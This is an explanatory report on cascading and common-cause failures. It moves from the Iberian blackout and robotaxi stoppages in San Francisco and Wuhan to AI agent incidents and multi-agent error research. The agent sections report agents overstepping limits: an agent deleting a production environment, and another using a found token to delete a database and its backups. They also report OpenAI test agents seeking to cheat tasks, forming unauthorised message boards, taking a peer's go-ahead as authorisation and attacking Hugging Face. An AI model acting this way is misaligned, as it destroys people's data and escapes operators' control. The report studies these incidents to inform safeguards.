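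But other plants can make up for a damaged plant's lost output, while nobody could replace the electricity lost in the blackout. If replacement power costs an extra €50 per MWh and each missing MWh costs customers €5,000, the damaged plant's lost output costs about €88 million and the blackout about €1 billion. At these assumed prices, preventing the blackout would be worth losing the output of eleven such plants, not counting the price of their transformers. The conclusion reverses if the overvoltage would also destroy the grid's own transformers, because the grid might then be impossible to restart for months.

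Most equipment can withstand a moderate overvoltage for a while, so it seldom has to disconnect at once to avoid damage. A Spanish order of 2020 requires plants to tolerate 440 kV, or 110 per cent of the nominal voltage, for at least an hour, and up to 480 kV briefly. According to a passage from the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was above 110 per cent for 16 seconds. This does not prove that every plant could safely have waited, because the voltage might have stayed high for longer if the grid had not collapsed. But it suggests that relays which acted instantly disconnected their equipment sooner than necessary.

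The owners have little reason to use that time unless someone makes them. A company whose relay acts too late pays for a new transformer. If the relay acts too early, it loses a few hours of sales and everyone else bears the cost of the blackout. The panel therefore wants grid operators to check relay settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days, when a badly set relay has few consequences beyond the disconnection itself.

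## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when a whole fleet asked people for help

Unlike a protective relay, which disconnects a power plant without asking anyone, a driverless taxi that is unsure what to do can stop and ask a person. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark, and so many of Waymo's taxis asked for help at once that the people who answer them fell behind. Cars waited at intersections, and some blocked fire crews and an ambulance.

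### Who does what in a driverless taxi service

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 1,000 taxis in San Francisco at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Software in each car drives it. The company's fleet software, which is part of the control layer, assigns passengers, distributes updates and can tell cars to park or return to a depot. Human remote assistants respond when a car requests help with how to proceed.

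Remote assistants do not drive the cars. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the state distinguishes them from "remote drivers", who do drive and need a special permit. An assistant needs only an ordinary driving licence. At a dark traffic signal, an assistant can confirm that it is safe to cross, but the car still steers and brakes itself.

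Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a confirmation request to a human assistant and waits in place until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

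### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. Some traffic signals were dark as early as noon, although ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) puts the start of the main outage at about 1:09 p.m. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above usual, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and started parking cars or sending them back to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

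It is unclear why the trouble peaked so long after the signals failed. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors the trouble came from the blackout's scale and length combined with the software's caution at dark signals. The sun also set just before 5 p.m., which may have made unlit intersections harder to judge. Axios reports that mobile networks failed too, which could have slowed communication between cars and staff. Waymo's two written accounts mention neither possibility.

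Waymo reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The figure does not separate crossings made with human help from those made without it, so it does not show how well the cars would have managed alone.

The company first kept its figures on stopped cars confidential, then released them in the filing. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they had 1,593 stoppages. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at most 64, someone had to fetch the car. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

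Officials have sometimes reported the number of stops as the number of cars that stopped. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and CalMatters reports that the legislator Lori Wilson spoke of over a thousand. There were 829 cars in the area, and each stopped about twice on average.

### What happened to the emergency services

The best record of the consequences is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The filing reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late.

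Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the early hours. That may be true, but it may also leave out something important, since this blockage happened well before 5 p.m. That evening, another Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying it by 40 minutes. A third blocked a unit going to a fire near Grant Avenue.

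Emergency dispatchers had to call a special Waymo hotline to have a car moved, and this became a second queue. They made 31 calls, one of which lasted 53 minutes. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the city thinks the dispatchers spent most of that time on hold.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Refusing new passengers does not move a car that is already stuck. Cars returning to a depot probably had to cross more dark intersections, so the recovery itself may have led to more requests for help. Waymo sent the cars back in waves, much as Amazon's engineers limited the work reaching their overloaded server manager.

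The city warns that its records are incomplete, because its staff had more urgent work than reporting on the taxis. It also can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40 per cent that day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars.

### How a small staff can fall far behind

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 50 remote assistants, and each request takes one minute of staff time. The assistants can answer 50 × 60 = 3,000 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car sends two requests an hour, for a total of 2,000. If the cars send them independently, more than 50 will arrive in well under 1 per cent of minutes, so hardly any car has to wait.

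During a blackout, many cars ask for help at the same time because they run the same software and meet the same dark traffic signals. This surge is a common-cause failure of the staffing plan. If each of 1,000 cars needs help 20 times an hour, the assistants receive 20,000 requests an hour. They answer 3,000, so the queue grows by 17,000 an hour.

The queue cannot grow at that rate for long, because there are only 1,000 cars and a waiting car sends no new requests. It levels off when cars join it as fast as the assistants release them. A moving car requests help every three minutes, so this happens when 150 cars are moving and sending 50 requests a minute, the most the assistants can handle. The other 850 are stationary in the queue. At 50 answers a minute, each car waits 17 minutes, drives for three and stops again. Most of the fleet would be stationary within ten minutes.

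The table compares three remedies, ignoring random variation.

| | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Minutes stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 150 | 850 | 17 |
| Twice as many assistants | 300 | 700 | 7 |
| Half the cars withdrawn | 150 | 350 | 7 |
| Nine in ten requests avoided | 968 | 32 | 1 |

Doubling the staff still leaves 700 cars stopped in the road. Withdrawing half the fleet removes 500 stopped cars without reducing the number that are moving, which is a strong argument for suspending service early. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after the surge began. Avoiding most of the requests works far better than adding staff or withdrawing cars.

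The example also shows that the number of stoppages is a poor measure of the harm. Increasing the number of assistants from 50 to 100 doubles each car's stoppages from three to six an hour, even though the car also spends twice as much time moving. The length of the stops matters more, but Waymo declined to say at a hearing in March 2026 how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

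The example leaves out that robotaxis can block one another, as some did in San Francisco, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. If an assistant clears the second car in a line to move, it still can't move until someone clears the first, so staff who treat each car separately may waste some of their answers.

### Bainbridge's argument about people in reserve

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic paper on leaving people to handle what machines cannot. It is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but still leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operators then mostly watch, and take over when something goes wrong.

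Watching an automated process prepares operators poorly for taking control of it. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, yet a process that has gone wrong takes more skill than usual to control. They also need time to work out what it is doing before they can act sensibly. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

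This describes San Francisco only in part. Waymo's assistants answer requests from cars every day, so they had more practice than Bainbridge's operators, and confirming that a car may cross an intersection is presumably not very hard. They mainly lacked time. Bainbridge was writing about operators responsible for one plant, whereas a robotaxi company shares a few people among many cars and relies on the cars not all needing help at once.

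Her reasoning still applies here, because better cars justify a smaller staff. Suppose improved software cuts ordinary requests in the example from 2 per car per hour to 0.2, and the company reduces its assistants from 50 to 5. If the software does not also reduce requests during a blackout, the 20,000 requests are about 67 times what the staff can answer, up from about 7 times. Waymo would not tell the supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars.

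Tesla (2026), a rival, told the commission that its cars completed all their rides that day without interruption. Those cars use driver-assistance software and each has a human driver, so the number of people who can take over grows with the fleet. We can learn little from this about how Tesla's software would perform alone, but it does show the advantage of this kind of fallback.

The people managing the emergency do seem to have lacked skill. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Fortune. The hotline had also failed before, on 8 June 2025. By the city's account, dispatchers called it five times that day, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Waymo had therefore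 been warned about the hotline before the December blackout, though its description of the blackout as a "novel challenge" is fair given its size.

According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, Jain told the supervisors that Waymo can add remote assistants as demand rises, and that it made no difference that some of them work in the Philippines. He may be right about the location, but on 20 December Waymo evidently did not add assistants fast enough.

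### What Waymo and the regulators changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, giving the cars there more context and reducing requests. Marking regions this way is the most effective remedy in the table if the cars judge the intersections correctly. The company also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency.

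With fewer checks, people have fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. Even if the cars had made all 7,000 crossings without help or a collision, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 crossing in 2,300 leads to a collision. Some checks may still be worth making, especially at large or busy intersections.

Both new tools are also specific to dark signals. An earthquake could damage roads, start fires and cut off mobile networks, giving cars many reasons to ask for help. Koopman argued that regulators would be "derelict" not to require some proof now that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

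California tightened its rules in 2026, but it had started before the blackout. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) put the first draft out for comment in April 2025, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials declare an area off limits, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. They must also report immobilized vehicles, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet when safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

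The 30-second rule addresses the hotline. The two-minute rule may achieve less in a blackout, because a company can send the order on time to a car that is still waiting for permission to cross. At the Grant Avenue fire, the city sent its first message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m., and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold about the car in the way. The department's summary of the rules mentions training and licences for remote staff but no minimum staffing level.

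San Francisco wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, along with joint exercises to test them. An exercise could send the assistants many simulated requests at once to show when they fall behind, and no cars would have to stop.

The California Public Utilities Commission had not taken this up by September 2026. Its proposed decision that month, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers matters such as permits and airports but does not list stoppages among its issues. According to Conklin's *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), a bill that would set standards for remote operators and for local technicians who attend incidents was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly in August.

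### The cars that stopped in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that over a hundred cars stopped and that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Baidu had more than 500 cars in the city, according to TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'*, so perhaps a fifth stopped. It is unclear whether the rest kept driving or were off the road at the time.

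The police confirmed the stoppage and attributed it to a "system failure", which City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes as a preliminary finding. A recorded message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation, because so many cars had stopped at the same time. These accounts are compatible, but they do not establish which part failed or why.

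If the police are right, the fault in Wuhan was in Baidu's own system, whereas the trouble in San Francisco began with a power cut that Waymo did not cause. More remote assistants would have shortened the waits in San Francisco, but they would have been little use in Wuhan if the cars could not reach them. A Baidu customer service agent told City News Service that staff could look into the matter only with a vehicle number, and claimed to know of no wider malfunction.

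The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the Wuhan cars did not pull over and that some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads. Leaving the traffic lane without help would be a better fallback in both cities. Waymo's cars parked when the company told them to, and software could make them park on their own when a request for help goes unanswered for a few minutes. This would not work everywhere. An elevated road may have nowhere to stop, and a car halfway across an intersection with dead traffic lights has to finish crossing first, which may be what it needed help with.

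## AI agents given control of live computer systems: incidents of 2025 and 2026

Unlike a robotaxi, which stops and waits when it needs help, an AI agent that gets stuck while working on a computer system can often try another approach, because nobody has fixed its steps in advance. In three prominent incidents between December 2025 and July 2026, agents took approaches that nobody expected. Two of these incidents, at Amazon and at a small software company called PocketOS, each involved one agent making a single deletion. In the third, hundreds of agents under test at OpenAI attacked another company, and the incident spread across several systems.

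### What changes when the controller is an AI agent

A protective relay opens a switch when one measurement crosses a limit, whereas an AI agent receives a goal and uses a language model to work out the steps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government cyber agencies, gives minimising a server's downtime as an example of such a goal.

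The flexibility is useful. In Amazon's outage of October 2025, the programs that maintained the database's address kept failing in the same way until engineers stepped in. An agent might have found a way around the missing record. But an agent can reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. The guidance gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart.

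Permissions matter more for AI agents than for ordinary software. A backup program may hold a credential, such as a password or token, that would also let it delete the database. Granting this access is careless but usually harmless, because the program contains no instruction to delete anything. An agent, however, may try anything its credentials allow.

Agents are also easy to copy, so a company that starts a thousand of them may be running one model a thousand times. Unlike a thousand engineers, the copies all have the same weaknesses. If they can exchange messages, one copy's mistake can also influence the others.

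### Amazon's Kiro and the dispute over its cause

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in one region lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, puts the interruption at 13 hours. Four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, software and settings that a service runs on. Employees said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the changes had not required a second person's approval, though they normally would.

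Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". An engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have had. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also stressed that the incident was small, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told Reuters that the event had not interrupted "AWS generally".

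These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's published statement does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment or that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have given the same command. But the deletion required a decision as well as permission, and the newspaper's sources say that Kiro made that decision.

Blaming Kiro in particular would require knowing whether an engineer given the same task would have made the same choice, and neither side gives evidence on that. Amazon said it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, and it sells Kiro to other companies. Some of the employees were sceptical of AI tools and of a target for 80 per cent of developers to use them weekly.

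Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about the number of incidents. Employees described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In a later statement, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Some disruption evidently occurred, and the disagreement seems to be about whether it counts as an AWS outage. The newspaper's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* still reported at least two incidents.

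After December, Amazon required peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use, and added staff training. Peer review is sensible on either account, because a second engineer can stop a bad deletion whoever proposed it.

### How one credential reached PocketOS's database and its backups

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 25 April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, described in a post how an agent had deleted the company's production database the previous afternoon, in about nine seconds. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

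The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* summarises Crane's account. The agent encountered a login that did not match what a system expected. It found a token and used it to send a command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted a volume (a virtual disk). PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this.

The volume held both the live data and the recent backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command deleted both. Backups like these can help if a program corrupts the database, but they do not protect against deletion of the volume. In the beta-factor model, β for such a deletion is 1. A copy under a separate account, with a credential the agent could not reach, would have survived the command.

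The disruption lasted 30 hours. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both Crane and Railway said the data had been restored.

Most of the other details come from Crane alone, and some come from the agent's explanation, which he presented as a written confession. The Verge advises treating these details with caution. A language model asked why it did something will usually produce a plausible answer, but that answer is new text, not a record of what happened inside the model. Railway's record of the command would be better evidence of what the agent did, though not of why it did it.

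### Which actions a person should approve

Requiring a person to approve every step could have prevented both deletions, but it would also remove much of the reason for using an agent. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one action in 100,000 is a destructive mistake, the company suffers one such mistake every ten days on average. At 30 seconds per approval, checking every action would take about 83 hours of staff time a day. If one action in 500 deletes something, checking only the deletions would take ten minutes a day.

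Even this would miss some mistakes. Overwriting a file or changing a setting can destroy data without looking like a deletion, and someone who approves twenty harmless requests a day may stop reading them. A hosting company can reduce the risk further by keeping old versions of data for a few days, whatever command changed or deleted it, so that the data can be recovered even if nobody recognised the mistake in advance.

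Some small actions are hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a case in which someone's AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Restoring the gym's database from a backup would not help a customer who had already missed a class.

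### Official warnings about connected agents

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published the joint guidance in May 2026. The guidance divides the risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The Amazon and PocketOS deletions fall mainly under privilege, because in both cases an agent could do more than anyone had intended.

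Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. The agencies illustrate them with an invented scenario:

1. Several agents plan work, look up information and carry out tasks, and they delegate to one another with few checks.
2. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes them replan and hand over unclear tasks again and again. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system.
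3. As parts of the system fail, some agents produce false information, which others accept as true.
4. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool. The tool sends harmful instructions back into the system, and another agent follows them because it trusts its peers.

If failed tasks cause more replanning, the second step could become a self-sustaining overload like the one in Amazon's server manager. The third step has no real counterpart in the earlier cases. A telephone switch could crash its neighbour, but those failures did not involve one system persuading another. The scenario shows how such a failure might unfold, but not how likely it is.

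OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, also treats the problem as a separate category. Cascading failures are the eighth entry in its list for agents, which was announced in December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). A draft of that entry, *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (Henderson and Nagpal), describes a single faulty or compromised agent setting off "a chain reaction of failures across interconnected agents". The published definition, as quoted in *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection* (Fainstein), is similar and lists false output, malicious input, a corrupted tool and poisoned memory as possible starting points. By this definition neither deletion was a cascading failure, because no fault passed from one agent to another.

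*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a small incident in a public experiment where several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted. The whole group then tried to recover the list, even though people kept telling them it had never existed. The Gradient Institute concludes that a system of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe or reliable itself.

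The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Amazon and PocketOS would have avoided their deletions by following this advice. But it would also rule out many of the jobs companies buy agents for, including most repairs to live systems, so many companies will probably not follow it fully.

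### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of them left their test environment and reached outside systems.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

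Many of the agents on the board had tasks that could not be solved as set, and they were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents divided up the work. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often delegated parts of their work to others. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from this agent, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the rest useful information. But agents also sometimes got in one another's way or ignored requests to stop.

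Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But a published description of the test had led them to expect, wrongly, that an automated scorer would also check how they had found the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

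Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, and activity against Hugging Face fell. METR could not establish why they stopped. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI's security staff did not link the company's agents to the attack until 20 July, although one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May.

METR's numbers are estimates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 long transcripts, too many to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught several of the analysis agents' errors late and found that they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The message counts are probably more reliable than the descriptions of motive, because the board survived as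 a record.

### What shared training explains

The incident combined a common cause with a cascade. The common cause was that most of the agents were the same model working on similar tasks. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of the internal model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". (The 95 per cent is only suggestive, since it also depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI launched.)

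The best evidence for the effect of training is that agents started communicating again after losing all their earlier messages. They had used a message board in June, but OpenAI accidentally erased it on 6 July when it rebuilt an internal service after an outage. New tests began the next evening, and within about 20 hours agents had set up another board. About five hours later, a different agent, unaware of that board, set up the one that most of them came to use. A shared tendency can explain why agents set up these boards without the old messages to prompt them.

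OpenAI believes the tendency came from training in which it allowed agents to work together, and that the model carried the habit over to tasks it was supposed to do alone. Unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports evidence that training had inadvertently reinforced some of the other behaviour behind the incident. If agents scored better in training because they exchanged messages, those messages may have shaped the model that later copies ran on, in which case the two explanations overlap.

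The model's behavior evidently depended on the conditions it ran in as well as its training. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to break into computer systems during this test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

### What shared messages explain

Hundreds of agents chose the same company on the same day because of messages on the board. Shared training might lead many stuck agents to look for a way to cheat, but it does not explain the common target and timing. Early on 11 July, one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face. After another agent confirmed it and posted the result, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon took part.

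OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not cover attacks on an outside company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Presumably it would not have continued then without the go-ahead, though it might have found another reason later.

A message board can spread behaviour more easily than links between pairs of machines. Suppose a post reaches n agents, each acts on it with probability p, and each agent that acts writes an equally persuasive post. One post then leads to np more on average, so

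λ = np

λ passes 1 if each of 20 readers acts on more than 5 per cent of posts, or if each of 500 readers acts on more than 0.2 per cent. A large board can therefore sustain a cascade even when the agents ignore nearly everything they read. The formula overestimates the spread later in a cascade, because the same readers see post after post and most of those who can be persuaded have already joined.

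The value of λ cannot be determined from the board's growth. The board had 53 agents posting after three hours and 76 after six, but much of the later increase came when OpenAI launched new batches of agents. The 90 per cent figure also does not apply to the model's copies in general. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6 per cent of them, and they were probably more persistent or more thoroughly stuck than the rest.

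Some agents read the board and refused to take part. One noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and left. Others stayed but objected to particular tactics, such as emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. Copies with the same training that saw many of the same messages still did not all act alike. This may be partly because they had different tasks and histories, and because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

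Separating the two influences properly would require running the same agents on the same tasks with and without a way to communicate, and comparing how many attacked outside systems. OpenAI now rewards models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely, which should weaken the motive the stuck agents shared. It is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should make messages from other agents less persuasive. Every copy of a model will share any habits it learns this way, along with any faults the training failed to correct.

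## Experiments on how errors pass between AI agents and how often models err alike

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared both training and messages, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Researchers have studied the two separately under simpler conditions. Some measure whether a mistake grows or shrinks as agents pass work to one another, as in a cascade. Others measure how often different models give the same wrong answer, which would make them prone to common-cause failures.

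Most of these experiments use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, so errors are easy to count and harm nobody.

### Five ways to organise the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group. The agents did financial analysis, web research, office tasks and planning in the game Minecraft. They ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 2026 revision added two sets of programming tasks, bringing the total to 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents.

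In the simplest kind of group, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers. In the second, a coordinator divided the task and reviewed the results. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth had a coordinator, and its agents could also message one another directly. Groups typically had three or four agents.

The paper reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents working separately and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. The original text defines this as the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. That definition cannot be reconciled with the paper's own success rates, because a value of 17.2 would mean that separate agents failed about 17 times as often as one agent. The table gives the failure rates calculated from those success rates, averaged over the four original sets of tasks.

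| Arrangement | Tasks failed | Compared with one agent | Published "error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Coordinator | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Debate among equals | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and direct messages | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The single agent failed at more than half the tasks, so even a group that failed at everything would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The revised text calls the published figures "trace-level", meaning they come from the record of what the agents wrote while working. Many mistakes in that record evidently did not affect whether the task succeeded.

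The same paper also measured the rate of factual errors. On this third measure, separate agents did 4.6 per cent worse than a single agent, and groups with some form of checking did 22.7 per cent better on average. Groups with checking therefore did better than separate agents on all three measures, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the measure. The failure rates matter most to anyone deciding whether to rely on such a group, and on those a group with a coordinator did only as well as a single agent.

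Because the separate agents never exchanged messages, the figure of 17.2 reflects errors that reached the combined answer because nobody checked them, not errors that spread from agent to agent.

Suppose three agents each do one part of a task, each part is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and one wrong part spoils the result. If nothing checks their work and the errors are independent, the result is wrong 1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent of the time, 2.7 times as often as one part. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that under these assumptions this ratio cannot exceed the number of agents. If a coordinator catches three errors in four and adds none of its own, each part is wrong only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the result about 7 per cent.

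### When groups helped and when they hurt

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's revenue while another studied its costs, a coordinator cut the failure rate from 65 to 37 per cent. In Minecraft planning, where each step changes which materials are available for the next, every kind of group did worse than a single agent. Separate agents failed 83 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a single agent.

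Some of this has little to do with errors spreading. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave each group roughly the same total amount of text to work with as the single agent, so each member could reason less. A company that gave every agent as much as the single agent had might see better results.

The researchers' statistical analysis found no significant link between error amplification and performance after controlling for other measures. This is weak evidence that amplification is harmless, because they assigned each arrangement one amplification value for all tasks. That left only five values to compare, and arrangements with different values also differed in how many messages they exchanged.

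With a coordinator, agents left out necessary information in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents. But adding direct messages between the agents raised the rate of misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what from 1.8 per cent to 12.4 per cent. With both in place, numerical errors reached 26.4 per cent, compared with 20.9 to 24.1 per cent for single agents, because agents passed on rounding mistakes and built on them.

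### Groups with one faulty agent

To study what one especially bad agent can do to a group, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deliberately added one in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. In one method, they rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would do its job while slipping in errors that were hard to notice. In the other, they intercepted the agent's messages and corrupted them, by default a fifth of the lines or sentences in each.

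The researchers tested six existing systems, built with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging text quality. Two systems passed work along a line from one agent to the next. Two were flat, with agents discussing the work as equals, and two were hierarchical, with a top agent that weighed answers from those below.

Average performance fell by 23.7 per cent in the linear systems, 10.5 per cent in the flat ones and 5.5 per cent in the hierarchical ones. The ranking was the same for both models and both methods. Hierarchical systems probably did best because the agent at the top receives several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one. In a linear system, the next agent usually has only the faulty work to build on.

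The hierarchies contained most of the damage, but the faulty agent was never the one at the top. It was a debater or a problem-solver, and a working judge or critic made the final decision. A faulty coordinator could mislead every agent below it. There were only two systems of each kind, so the results may also reflect other differences in their design.

Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent in translation. One wrong line can stop a program from working, whereas a slightly clumsy sentence does little harm to a translation. Adding an inspector that corrected messages, and instructing agents to challenge what they received, recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance, though the inspector itself was not faulty.

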